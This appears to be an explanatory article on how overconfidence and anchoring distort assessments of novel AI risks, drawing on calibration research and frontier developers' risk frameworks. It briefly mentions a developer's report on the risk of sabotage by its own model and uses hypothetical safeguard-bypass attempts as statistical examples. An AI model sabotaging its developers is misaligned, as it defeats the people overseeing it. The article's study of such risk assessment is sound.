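# Overconfidence and Anchoring in the Assessment of Novel AI Risks

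## The two biases and where they enter an AI risk assessment

Overconfidence and anchoring are systematic errors in human judgement. An overconfident person is surer of something than their knowledge justifies. Anchoring occurs when a number someone has just considered pulls their next estimate towards it, even if the number is irrelevant to the question. Psychologists have studied both for more than half a century, mostly with general-knowledge questions whose answers the experimenter can look up.

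Companies that build advanced AI systems and organisations that use them now have to judge how dangerous a new system is, often before anyone outside has used it. They have few past cases to go on and may learn late or never whether an earlier judgement was right. People who write about AI risk often conclude that both biases must be at their worst under these conditions.

### Overconfidence and how to measure it

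In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy found that researchers had used the word "overconfidence" for three different things. Overestimation is thinking that one's performance or ability is better than it is, as when a student believes he answered five of ten quiz questions correctly but got only three right. Overplacement is thinking that one ranks higher among others than one does, as when a student believes she had the best score in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure that one's belief is accurate, even when the belief is unflattering. Suppose 100 students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five on the quiz. If 20 of them scored above five, the group was too sure that it had done badly. Someone who expects a new AI system to cause a disaster can be just as overprecise as someone who thinks it harmless.

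Roughly 64% of the empirical studies that Moore and Healy counted dealt with overestimation and only 31% with overprecision. Someone who cites "the overconfidence literature" as evidence about risk estimates is therefore citing work that is mostly about overestimation. Overestimation tends to reverse on easy tasks, and overplacement tends to reverse on hard ones. Overprecision is more consistent, and in the studies they reviewed, asking the question differently made it larger or smaller but did not reverse it.

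Overprecision, or stating too narrow a range of uncertainty, is the form of overconfidence that matters most for risk estimates, because a risk estimate is a belief about the world and decisions about danger depend on the unlikely, bad end of the range. Suppose a company will hold back a model if some measure of harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Its best estimate is below the threshold, but its evidence leaves a 12% chance that the true value is above. If the company's experts state their uncertainty as half as wide as it should be, and errors follow a normal distribution, the chance they report falls to 1%, although their best estimate has not changed. Overestimation and overplacement enter less directly, for instance when a testing team thinks it has drawn more out of a model than it has, or when a company ranks its own safeguards above its rivals'.

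Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. Researchers test it by asking people for ranges, such as a 90% range, which the person is 90% sure contains the true value. The hit rate is the share of true values that fall inside the ranges, and the surprise index is the share that fall outside. If an analyst gives ten 90% ranges and six contain the true value, the hit rate is 60% instead of the claimed 90%, and the surprise index is 40% instead of about 10%. Under the bell-curve assumption, ranges half as wide as they should be would give almost the same hit rate, 59%.

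Bad luck is a poor explanation for the analyst's misses, because a perfectly calibrated person would miss four or more of ten such ranges only about 1.3% of the time. Eight hits out of ten would show very little, since the same person would miss two or more about 26% of the time. Both figures assume that the misses are independent. If all ten ranges concern the same AI model, one wrong assumption can make several of them wrong at once. Testing calibration properly takes many questions with known answers, which assessors of new AI systems lack. Even a good score doesn't prove knowledge, because an analyst who gives nine absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one will probably hit 90% without providing any useful information.

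Tversky and Kahneman pointed out in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) that people rarely notice their own miscalibration because almost nobody groups past predictions by the probability they gave them. In most of the studies they surveyed, the true value fell outside people's 98% confidence ranges about 30% of the time, among novices and sophisticated participants alike.

### Anchoring

In the standard anchoring experiment, the experimenter first asks whether a quantity is higher or lower than a given number, the anchor, and then asks for an estimate of the quantity. Tversky and Kahneman produced their anchors by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of the participants. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number on the wheel, and then what the percentage was. The number was plainly random, yet the median estimate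 was 25 in the group that got 10 and 45 in the group that got 65.

To put a size on the effect, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, first put their questions to people who saw no anchor. They then took the 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers as the low and high anchors for everyone else. Their anchoring index compares how far apart the estimates ended up with how far apart the anchors were:

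anchoring index = (median estimate of high-anchor group − median estimate of low-anchor group) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

In a hypothetical example, two groups of biologists estimate what percentage of untrained people could complete a certain laboratory procedure with an AI model's help. One group first considers whether the figure is above or below 10%, the other whether it is above or below 60%. Their median estimates are 22% and 42%. The anchoring index is (42 − 22) ÷ (60 − 10), or 0.4, so the medians differ by four points for every ten points between the anchors. The index is 0 when the anchors have no effect and 1 when the medians differ by as much as the anchors do. Jacowitz and Kahneman's own questions gave a mean index of 0.49, according to *Fooling with facts* (2019), a later online experiment.

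The index measures how far an anchor moves an estimate, whether or not the movement is justified. The number on a wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, so any movement towards it is a mistake. Most numbers that circulate in an AI company, such as the previous model's score, a colleague's forecast or a published estimate, carry some information. An assessor should move some way towards them, and only movement beyond what the information justifies is bias. *Fooling with facts* found a higher mean index, 0.61, but its hints usually described the past size of the quantity being estimated, so participants had some reason to follow them.

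An anchor can also be a person's own best guess, and Tversky and Kahneman attribute overprecision partly to this kind of anchoring. In their account, someone asked for a high value that the truth will probably not exceed starts from their best guess and adjusts upward too little. They also adjust downward too little when asked for a low value, so the range is too narrow. If this explanation is right, asking the question differently should change the result, and it did. Participants who were given a value and asked for the odds that the truth exceeded it erred slightly towards caution instead.

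### Chance, ignorance and the outcome nobody listed

How wide a range should be depends on what the person does not know. They may not know the result of a chance process with familiar odds, like the next throw of a die. They may not know a quantity with a definite value, such as the length of the Nile, in which case research can narrow the range. Or they may not know which outcomes are possible, which Steele and Stefánsson call "limited awareness" in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021).

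Their example is a conservationist who wants to rid Australia of an invasive cactus, the prickly pear, by releasing a moth. The conservationist considers two possibilities, that the moth will eat the cactus and that it will not, and gives them probabilities of, say, 90% and 10%. But the moth might also eat native plants and become a pest itself, which the conservationist has not considered. Because the probabilities of the listed outcomes must add up to 100%, an outcome that nobody has thought of gets a probability of zero. When the moth was released in the 1920s, it controlled the cactus, but other imported pest controls in Australia turned out worse.

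*Don't know, can't know* (Spiegelhalter and Riesch, 2011) divides uncertainty more finely, into five kinds: uncertainty about events, about a model's parameters, about which model is right, from failings that the analysts acknowledge, and from failings they don't know about. The coarser division is enough to show the difficulty for a forecaster. Forecasters can learn the odds of a chance process from repeated trials and estimate a quantity by measuring it, but neither method shows how much probability to leave for outcomes nobody has listed. Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can learn to recognise situations in which surprises are likely, so it is reasonable to leave some, though how much is a matter of judgement.

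A new AI system involves all of this at once. A language model can answer the same request differently on different tries, so an attempt to get round its safeguards may work only some of the time. This is chance in a known process, and testers can measure the rate by repeating the attempt often enough. A large enough trial could measure the model's uplift, meaning how much it adds to what a person could do without it, but an assessor may have to estimate uplift without one. Because the system is general-purpose, some harms appear only after other people have built it into products its developer never saw.

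Past incidents are a limited guide to novel AI harms. Incident databases rely largely on voluntary reports and over-represent events that attracted attention, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a survey of how organisations handle the risks of the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes "High" capabilities, which could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, from "Critical" ones, which could open unprecedented pathways. Past cases are therefore least useful for assessing the more serious level.

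### The steps of an assessment

There is no single procedure for assessing AI risk, but at the large developers the work usually consists of a handful of steps. All of these steps, including those that produce data, leave gaps that someone has to fill with judgement.

| Step | What data can supply | What judgement has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the risks and set thresholds | Past incidents, existing lists of risks | Which other harms to look for, and how much risk to accept |
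| Test the model's capabilities | Scores on set tasks | Whether the tests drew out everything the model can do |
| Interpret the results | Trials with people and records of real use, where they exist | What a score means for harm outside the test |
| Estimate a probability (in some assessments only) | Statistics for some links in the chain of events | Numbers for the remaining links |
| Decide whether the model meets a threshold | The results of the earlier steps | The size of the safety margin, and the call in a borderline case |

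Capability tests supply most of the hard data, but they measure what a model can do, not the risk it poses. Ziosi and colleagues add that small changes in a test's wording can shift its results. Testers may also give the model fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. There is little guidance on how to turn a score into an estimate of risk, so staff and outside experts make the estimate themselves.

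When an assessment includes a probability, analysts usually break a harmful scenario into events and estimate the probability of each. Where data are lacking, they may use expert elicitation, a formal procedure for getting probabilities or quantities from experts. Anchoring could distort the combined probability even if every individual estimate were right. Tversky and Kahneman found that people judge the chance of a combination of events to be too close to the chances of the individual events. An attack that needs five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, succeeds only about 33% of the time, but people will tend to guess higher. If ten independent safeguards each have a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 40%, but people will tend to guess lower. Anchoring can therefore lead analysts to overestimate a risk that requires every event to happen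 and underestimate one that requires any single event.

The threshold decision reduces all this to a yes or a no. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to build in a safety margin for what their tests may have missed, though Ziosi and colleagues find that company frameworks often leave it out. Even if every company included one, overprecision would still do harm, because people who see little uncertainty will set a small margin. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. They may have to act on very incomplete evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had "preliminary evidence" that its upcoming model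 Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

Anthropic reported the same difficulty with its model Claude Opus 4.6. It determined that the model did not cross one of its thresholds, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a longer report on the risk of sabotage by the model instead of relying on those assessments alone.

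Organisations that use AI systems but don't develop them often score each risk for likelihood and impact and place it on a grid. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, describe both scores as largely intuitive. They expect a first figure, whether from a colleague, a preliminary analysis or the assessor's own first impression, to limit later revisions. They cite general research on judgement, not observations of people scoring AI risks. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) extends a 2008 chapter on biases and global risks by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It also presents no direct observations of anchoring in AI forecasts. Roy-Stang and Davies imagine a respected researcher predicting that machines will do all jobs within five to seven years, and colleagues then adjusting their own forecasts towards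 those numbers. The example is plausible, but they suggest testing whether anchors influence AI forecasts at all.

### Does less knowledge mean more bias?

People who know less about a subject usually make larger errors about it, but they are more overprecise only if they fail to widen their ranges as fast as their errors grow. If their errors are four times as large as an expert's and their ranges are four times as wide, their hit rate will be as good as the expert's. Anchoring raises a similar complication, because people who know little have good reason to rely more on any informative number available.

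The claim that both biases are at their worst with new AI systems is empirical and could be false. It depends on whether the biases grow as knowledge shrinks and, if they do so among volunteers answering quiz questions, whether they also do so among specialists who have weeks to study a model, test results to consult and colleagues to argue with.

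## Theory: why the biases could grow as knowledge shrinks

Psychologists and economists have proposed several mechanisms that could make overprecision or anchoring grow as knowledge shrinks. Most are quantitative enough to show how large the effect could be and when it would reverse.

### Ranges that don't widen enough

Suppose an assessor's errors follow a normal distribution, with overestimates as common as underestimates. A 90% range must then reach 1.645 standard deviations either side of the best estimate, because 90% of a normal distribution lies that close to its centre. Now the assessor turns to a less familiar kind of system. The errors become k times as large, but the assessor keeps giving ranges of the old width. Measured against the new errors, those ranges reach only 1.645 ÷ k standard deviations either way, so

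hit rate = 2Φ(1.645 ÷ k) − 1

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If errors double, the ranges reach 0.82 standard deviations and the hit rate falls to 59%. If errors quadruple, they reach 0.41 and the hit rate falls to 32%. An assessor who widens the ranges by a factor w gets 2Φ(1.645 × w ÷ k) − 1, so the hit rate depends only on how w compares with k.

| Errors grow by a factor of | Ranges widen by a factor of | Hit rate of the "90%" ranges |
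|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (no change) | 59% |
| 4 | 1 (no change) | 32% |
| 4 | 2 | 59% |
| 4 | 3 | 78% |
| 4 | 4 | 90% |
| 4 | 8 | 99.9% |

An assessor who doubles the width of their ranges when errors have quadrupled is as badly calibrated as one who keeps the same ranges when errors have doubled. Wider ranges for a new system than for an old one therefore don't prove good calibration. In the general-knowledge studies that Moore and Healy cite, 90% ranges contained the right answer less than half the time. By the same formula, those ranges were less than 41% as wide as they should have been.

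Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, tested whether people spread their estimates more widely when they know less. They asked 594 online participants to divide probability among a set of bins for quantities such as the commuting time of a randomly chosen worker in a particular US city. Some participants learned the city's median first, and they placed their probability more accurately. Those who didn't know the median should have spread their probability more widely, but their estimates were about as concentrated. On a scale from 0 (every bin equally likely) to 1 (all the probability in one bin), the average was 0.437 without the median and 0.433 with it. As a result, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 11 percentage points without the median and 8 points with it.

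In their second experiment, Soll and colleagues told some of the 672 participants the most common bin for three questions, then announced that the help would stop. Even with this warning, these participants spread their probability no more than those whose information stayed the same. The result resembles the hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence is larger on harder questions. Critics regard that effect as partly a statistical artefact. But a single hint is a small change in knowledge, and it made a difference of only a few points, so the experiment can't show what happens when someone goes from knowing a subject well to knowing almost nothing about it.

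A third experiment suggests where the reasoning goes wrong. Suppose someone thinks the most common bin holds 42% of workers but is only 60% sure which bin it is. If their second choice would hold 20%, the chance that a random worker falls in the bin they pick is 0.6 × 42% + 0.4 × 20%, or about 33%. Doubt about which bin is the most common should always lower the estimate. Participants who estimated the size of the most common bin, whichever it was, gave 42% on average. Those who picked a bin and estimated the chance of finding someone in it gave 41%, when the true figure was 28%. People who felt unsure did lower their estimates, but people who felt very sure raised theirs above the size of the largest bin, even though no bin can hold more workers than the largest one. Soll and colleagues think that people roughly average their sense of how much they know with their sense of how much the world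 varies, when they should add the two uncertainties.

Finance executives showed a similar pattern outside the laboratory. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) collected more than 13,300 forecasts of the coming year's return on the S&P 500, mostly from chief financial officers. Only 36.3% of returns fell inside their 80% ranges. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, whereas the middle 80% of past returns spanned 42.2 points. If returns were normally distributed, ranges that narrow would contain only about 34% of them even if perfectly centred, so narrowness alone can explain the misses. The hit rate was 59% in the calmest quarters. Calibration was worst in turbulent periods, when the executives lowered the bottom of their ranges, but not nearly enough.

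That looks like the third row of the table, a change in the right direction that is too small. But it supports the claim about ignorance less than it seems to, because a turbulent market is harder to predict without being a new subject, and the executives had long records of past returns to consult. The thousands of forecasts also share a few dozen overlapping outcomes, so a single crash makes many forecasters wrong at once.

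### Strong impressions from thin evidence

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Dale Griffin offered a different explanation, which distinguishes the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) from its weight (how much of it there is or how reliable its source is). They argued that people attend mainly to strength, so a glowing reference from someone who barely knows a job candidate makes employers too confident about that candidate.

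*Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990) reported their experiments. In one, 16 Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side three times in five, without knowing which side. They saw samples of 3 to 33 spins, each with more heads than tails, and estimated the probability that the coin favoured heads. The student who came closest to the correct answers won $20.

The correct answer follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The odds start even. A head is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 times as likely from a coin that favours heads as from one that favours tails, so each head multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5:

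odds that the coin favours heads = 1.5^(heads − tails)

Three heads in three spins, four in five, six in nine and ten in seventeen all leave a surplus of three heads. The odds are therefore the same in each case, at 1.5³, or 3.375 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. But the students' median answer fell as the number of spins rose, from 85% for three heads in three spins to 80% for four in five, 66.9% for six in nine and 59.5% for ten in seventeen. The proportion of heads influenced the answers nearly six times as much as the number of spins, although the two should have counted equally.

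The students were too cautious after seventeen spins by a larger margin (17.5 points) than they were too confident after three (8 points). After two heads in three spins, their median answer of 63% was close to the correct 60%. Scarce evidence produces serious overconfidence when it happens to be one-sided, which it often is. Three spins of a coin of this kind all land the same way 28% of the time, while seventeen spins do so only about once in 6,000 attempts.

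A demonstration of an AI system's dangers is often a small, one-sided sample. Suppose one team tries a method of bypassing a model's safeguards three times and succeeds every time, while another team tries a different method seventeen times and succeeds ten times. If each method works either 60% or 40% of the time, the two records are equally good evidence for the 60% rate. Colleagues who react as Tversky and Griffin's students did will find the first record far more convincing.

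Part of that reaction would be reasonable, because real testers don't know that the success rate must be 60% or 40%. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, three successes in three trials give a 94% chance that the method works more than half the time, while ten in seventeen give only a 76% chance. But three successes still leave the rate very uncertain, with a 90% range of 47% to 99% on the same assumption. Three failures would be just as easy to overread, since they leave a 5% chance that the method works more than 53% of the time. Testers who neglect weight can therefore be falsely reassured as easily as falsely alarmed.

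The students also paid too little attention to how likely something was before they saw the evidence. When the coin had a 10% chance of favouring heads, seven heads in ten spins should have raised the probability to 36%, but the median answer was 60%. When it had a 90% chance of favouring heads, five heads in ten spins should have left the probability at 90%, but the median answer was again 60%. People who react this way to a frightening test result will raise their estimate too far if the harm was very unlikely to begin with.

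Another of Tversky and Griffin's experiments bears more directly on ignorance. Students interviewed a stranger for five minutes, then predicted how they and the stranger would each play a game that rewards either cooperation or betrayal. Although they knew far less about the stranger, they were almost as confident in those predictions, averaging 83% compared with 84% for their own choices. They were right about the stranger 68% of the time and about themselves 81% of the time. According to Tversky and Griffin, people become quite overconfident even in predicting their own behaviour when the situation is unfamiliar.

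Later work found the same tendency in how people react to single pieces of information. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about which of two equally likely states was true. People overreacted to signals that were right less than about 64% of the time and underreacted to stronger ones. Prices in sports betting and stock options also moved too much when the outcome was far in the future and too little when it was near.

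People treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were, but the resulting error is small. A signal that justifies 51% confidence would leave people about 52% confident. These errors could add up over a long series of benchmark scores and anecdotes, but Augenblick and colleagues also found that people react too little to the number of signals they receive. Overreaction to weak evidence is therefore most worrying when a single striking result dominates the discussion.

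### Anchoring as an average

Someone who has a belief of their own and then meets another estimate can do better by combining the two than by ignoring either. If the errors in the two are independent, the best combination is an average that gives more weight to the more precise one:

weight on the anchor = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + anchor variance)

The prior is what the person believed before encountering the anchor. Its variance is the square of its standard deviation, a measure of spread. The anchor variance is the square of the error the person expects in the anchor. *"Bayesian anchoring" and the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes* (Fumarola, Kusmierz and Dekker, 2024) uses the same average in a model of hurried decisions.

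Small probabilities are easiest to average as powers of ten, so that 1 in 10,000 becomes −4 and 1 in 100 becomes −2. Suppose two assessors each believe that the yearly chance of some accident is 1 in 10,000, then read a published estimate of 1 in 100, which serves as the anchor. Both think the published estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, a spread of 1 on this scale. The first assessor knows the subject well and has a prior spread of 0.5 (a factor of about three), so the weight on the anchor is 0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 1²), or 0.2. The new estimate is 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × (−4) = −3.6, about 1 in 4,000. The second assessor knows little and has a prior spread of 2 (a factor of 100), so the weight on the anchor is 2² ÷ (2² + 1²), or 0.8. The new estimate is −2.4, about 1 in 250, which is about 16 times as high as the first assessor's.

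The anchoring index measures this same weight. If two groups share the same prior and see different anchors that they trust equally, their estimates differ by the weight times the distance between the anchors. The mean index in Jacowitz and Kahneman's experiment was 0.49, which the formula would give if people trusted the experimenter's number about as much as their own knowledge.

The assessor in the example has been rational so far. If the published estimate comes from people who studied the accident carefully, an ignorant assessor should give it most of the weight. For a number from a wheel of fortune, the anchor variance is in effect infinite, so the weight should be zero whatever the assessor knows. Counting the same information twice is a subtler mistake. If a colleague's forecast rests on the same published estimate, the errors of the two aren't independent, and treating them as separate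 evidence moves the assessor's estimate too far toward them.

The formula also connects anchoring with overprecision. Anyone who combines two estimates should become surer of the result, because the precisions (1 ÷ variance) add up. The ignorant assessor's spread falls from 2 to 0.89 after reading the anchor. If the anchor was worthless, the assessor has become more confident in a worse estimate. Assuming the prior was well calibrated, the assessor's 90% range would then contain the truth only about 41% of the time, compared with about 74% for the better-informed assessor making the same mistake. A misleading anchor therefore harms both the estimate and its range more when the assessor knows less.

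Fumarola and colleagues suggest that people may also give some probability to the anchor being exactly right. If both assessors put that probability at 50%, the well-informed one still ends up near 1 in 4,000, because their knowledge makes the anchor very unlikely to be right. The ignorant one knows too little to rule it out and moves from 1 in 250 to about 1 in 160. Fumarola and colleagues apply the model to choices between gambles, so they show how anchoring could depend on knowledge but don't test whether it does.

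### Adjustment that stops too soon

The averaging formula gives the estimate someone reaches but not how they reach it. The psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich proposed that people start at the anchor, move in the direction that seems right and stop at the first value they find plausible. That value is at the edge of their plausible range closest to the anchor, while their best estimate would be nearer the middle. The proposal mainly concerned anchors that people think of themselves, such as the previous model's figure, which an assessor might recall.

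Suppose the plausible range for each of the same two assessors is their 90% range around 1 in 10,000. The well-informed assessor adjusts down from 1 in 100 and stops at the top of the range, about 1 in 1,500. An assessor with a spread of 1 would stop at about 1 in 230. The ignorant assessor's range extends up to about 1 in 5, so 1 in 100 is already plausible and this assessor does not adjust at all.

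Both accounts imply that ignorance strengthens anchoring, but they predict different effects from extreme anchors. If the published figure were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100, the well-informed assessor would still stop adjusting at 1 in 1,500. Under the averaging formula, the same change would move the estimate from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 2,500.

The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths regard limited adjustment as a sensible use of effort. *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (Wesslen, Markant and colleagues, 2020) summarises their account, in which the mind improves an estimate in small steps that each take time, and should stop when further accuracy is no longer worth the time. Anchoring should then be strongest when time is valuable and errors matter little, and an online experiment by Lieder and colleagues supported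 this prediction.

A simplified version shows how knowledge could affect the size of the bias. Suppose each step of thinking closes a quarter of the remaining gap between a person's current estimate and the one they would reach with unlimited thought. Suppose also that a step is worth the effort only if it closes more than 0.1 powers of ten. The person then stops once the gap is below 0.4 powers of ten, a factor of about 2.5. Someone who knows less may close only a tenth of the gap with each step, in which case they stop once it is below one power of ten, a factor of ten.

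This account doesn't clearly support the view that anchoring is worst in AI risk assessment. Poor knowledge would make each step less productive, but a serious mistake about a dangerous model does far more harm than a wrong answer in a quiz. If errors mattered ten times as much relative to effort, the remaining gap would be ten times smaller in both cases. A launch deadline has the opposite effect because it makes time scarce. The account implies that an assessor's incentives may matter as much as the novelty of the system.

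### Missing feedback

People should become better calibrated if they see often enough how wrong they were. Studies have found overconfidence in physicians, lawyers and engineers. Tversky and Griffin name weather forecasters as the notable exception among experts, and point out that forecasters get immediate feedback on their predictions of rain.

Financial executives get feedback too, but they wait a year for the result of each one-year forecast. *Managerial Recalibration* (Boutros, Graham and Harvey, 2018) compared 4,249 pairs of forecasts that the same executives made a year apart. The executives widened their forecast ranges after a miss and narrowed them by much less after a hit, but the ranges stayed too narrow. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to the executives' initial conviction, which weakens the effect of each new outcome.

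A simplified calculation, based loosely on their learning model, shows how slow the process can be. Suppose a forecaster thinks typical errors are 6 points when they are really 16, and holds this belief as firmly as if it rested on 20 past outcomes. After one error of 16 points, the estimated variance is (20 × 6² + 16²) ÷ 21, which gives a typical error of 6.8 points. After ten such errors, which would take ten years if outcomes arrive once a year, the estimate is 10.5 points, still only about two-thirds of the true figure.

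Assessors of severe AI risks may get almost no usable outcomes. Suppose one assessor puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 250. Ten years without a disaster would shift the odds between the two estimates by only about 4%. If a company holds back a model because it seems too dangerous, nobody finds out whether it would have caused harm. The executives' behaviour after hits also suggests that a few uneventful releases could lead assessors to narrow their ranges when they have learned very little.

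Without feedback, people keep whatever calibration they start with. Most start with ranges that are too narrow, so missing feedback leaves them overconfident, though it does not cause the overconfidence by itself. Someone who starts with ranges that are too wide will keep those too.

### Outcomes nobody has listed

Steele and Stefánsson point out that under limited awareness, an outcome nobody has thought of gets a probability of zero. This lowers hit rates. Suppose an analyst's 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time when events follow a pathway on the analyst's list, but in a fifth of cases something else happens and the truth falls outside the range. The hit rate is then 0.8 × 90%, or 72%. If half of all cases fall outside the list, it is 45%. The unlisted share is probably larger for a new technology than for an old one, and analysts can't tell from their own data how large it is.

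*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) applies this argument to the most advanced AI systems. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. The list of harms from advanced AI is incomplete, whereas someone assessing a new drug already knows what liver damage looks like and mainly needs to find out how often the drug causes it. The paper models catastrophes as events that arrive at random, each with a loss of random size, and compares estimates based on past events alone with estimates that include imagined scenarios.

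Suppose that familiar harms cost $10 million a year on average, harms that analysts have imagined would add $30 million, and harms that nobody has imagined would add $60 million. An estimate based on past events would capture 10% of the expected loss. Adding the imagined scenarios would raise that to 40%, and the analysts would have no way of knowing that the other 60% was missing.

The argument supports wider ranges more strongly than higher estimates. Analysts can also overlook a safeguard, or a practical difficulty that would defeat an attacker, and so overestimate the risk. Carpenter and colleagues expect detailed scenarios to temper excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because people have to spell out how an implausible catastrophe would happen.

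*Known Unknowns* (Fox, Sloman and colleagues, 2015) proposes that ordinary overconfidence, too, often arises because people neglect the evidence they lack. Earlier researchers blamed biased handling of the evidence people had. If the proposal is right, overconfidence would grow as more evidence went missing, but only among people who did not notice it was missing.

### When ignorance makes people cautious

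Someone who notices the gap can avoid overprecision without learning anything more. A person who knows nothing about a set of yes-or-no questions is perfectly calibrated if they put 50% on every answer and get half of them right. In the third experiment by Soll and colleagues, participants rated their confidence on five levels from "not at all" to "extremely", and only those who chose the lowest level gave well-calibrated probabilities. This is evidence against a simple link between ignorance and overprecision, although people who were "slightly confident" still gave probabilities that were too high.

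Chip Heath and Tversky's results are harder to reconcile with the thesis, because people were more overconfident in the field where they felt expert. The participants considered themselves experts in football but not politics, or in politics but not football. They predicted 20 football games and 20 political contests, giving a probability for each prediction. They then ranked bets that, by their own estimates, all had the same chance of winning. They preferred a bet on their own field to a lottery, and a lottery to a bet on the field they knew less about. The lotteries would have won about 70% of the time, compared with 65% for predictions in the weaker field and 60% for those in the stronger field. At the same stated confidence, people were overconfident by about 10 points where they felt expert and about 5 points where they didn't.

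Feeling ignorant seems to protect people somewhat from overconfidence, so it matters a lot whether assessors of a new AI system feel ignorant. An AI company's staff know a great deal about models in general, which could make them feel competent to judge a biological or political harm they know much less about.

Ignorance also can't easily worsen both biases at once. In the averaging and adjustment accounts, anchoring grows because people feel less sure of their own view. Overprecision grows when their ranges don't reflect that uncertainty. Assessors who don't notice their own ignorance will give ranges that are too narrow, but they will also trust their own estimates and resist an anchor. If they notice it and widen their ranges properly, they will be well calibrated but easier to anchor.

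Both biases can grow together if people sense that they know little, rely on whatever number is available and still state narrow ranges. Soll and colleagues' results make this plausible, since most of their participants didn't turn their doubts into wide enough distributions. But the experiments included no misleading anchors, so we can only conjecture that the same people would also have followed a misleading number.

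## Laboratory experiments on overconfidence and task difficulty

The simplest way to test whether overconfidence grows as knowledge shrinks is to ask people both easy and hard questions. Psychologists have done this since at least the 1970s, often with two-option questions such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Participants pick an answer and say how likely it is to be right, from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) describe typical results. Answers that people called 70% likely were right about 60% of the time, and those they called 90% likely were right about 75% of the time. Even when people were certain, they were wrong about 20% of the time, and they were confident enough to bet money on being right.

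### Easy and hard questions

Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff studied how this gap depends on difficulty in experiments published in 1977. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) had already summarised the results. In two of the tasks, participants had almost no basis for judging whether European or Asian children had drawn a set of sketches, or whether stocks would be up or down in three weeks. They got 53% and 47% right, about what guessing would produce, and their stated confidence did not predict whether they were right.

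Other participants judged whether a European or an American had written a sample of handwriting. Those who first studied ten correctly labelled examples got 71% right, compared with 51% for those who studied unlabelled examples, and were much better calibrated.

On general-knowledge questions, the direction of the error changed with difficulty. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff divided 50 psychology graduate students into stronger and weaker scorers, and the questions into easier and harder ones. On the easier questions, the weaker students were right 85% of the time and 82% confident on average, while the stronger students were clearly underconfident. On the harder ones, the stronger students were right 69% of the time and 71% confident on average, while the weaker students were clearly overconfident. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect.

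Across 16 of these experiments, average accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The two were closely correlated (0.91), so people noticed when questions were harder, but their confidence fell less than half as much as their accuracy. If confidence rose in a straight line with accuracy between those extremes, people would switch from overconfidence to underconfidence at about 82% correct.

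Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also tested whether specialists are better calibrated in their own field. Psychology graduate students answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 about other subjects. They got 76% right on both sets, and their calibration was no better on the psychology questions. This was only one experiment with students, but it gives no evidence that expertise improves calibration beyond the effect of getting more answers right.

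### Ranges that should almost never miss

Risk assessors more often need ranges than answers to two-option questions. Granger Morgan, a risk analyst at Carnegie Mellon University, summarises 21 studies in which people answered more than 10,000 questions with ranges meant to have a 98% chance of containing the true value. If people were well calibrated, the true value would fall outside their ranges 2% of the time (a "surprise index" of 2%), but overconfidence was ubiquitous. *Uncertainty*, Morgan's 1990 book with Max Henrion, gives a fuller account.

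Lichtenstein and colleagues list surprise indices from eight early studies of 98% ranges, and these run from 5% to 50%. The median of the 17 results from people with no training in the task is 32%. By the bell-curve formula used earlier for 90% ranges, this implies that the ranges were about 43% as wide as they should have been.

Asking for more certainty made little difference when Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa put the same kinds of question to students at Harvard Business School. One group was asked for 98% ranges, and the true value fell outside them 46% of the time. Another was asked for 99.8% ranges, which should have missed the true value once in 500 questions but missed it 40% of the time. Students who gave "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values missed it 38% of the time. People seem to have trouble distinguishing unlikely values from extremely unlikely ones, which is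 worrying for anyone who asks experts about the most extreme outcomes of a risk.

Giving people relevant data did not eliminate overconfidence either. In an experiment by Thomas Brown, 31 people forecast quantities such as the consumer price index and received a long series of past figures with every question. For 11 of the 14 questions, using the lowest and highest past values as limits would have produced no surprises, yet the participants' surprise index was 42%.

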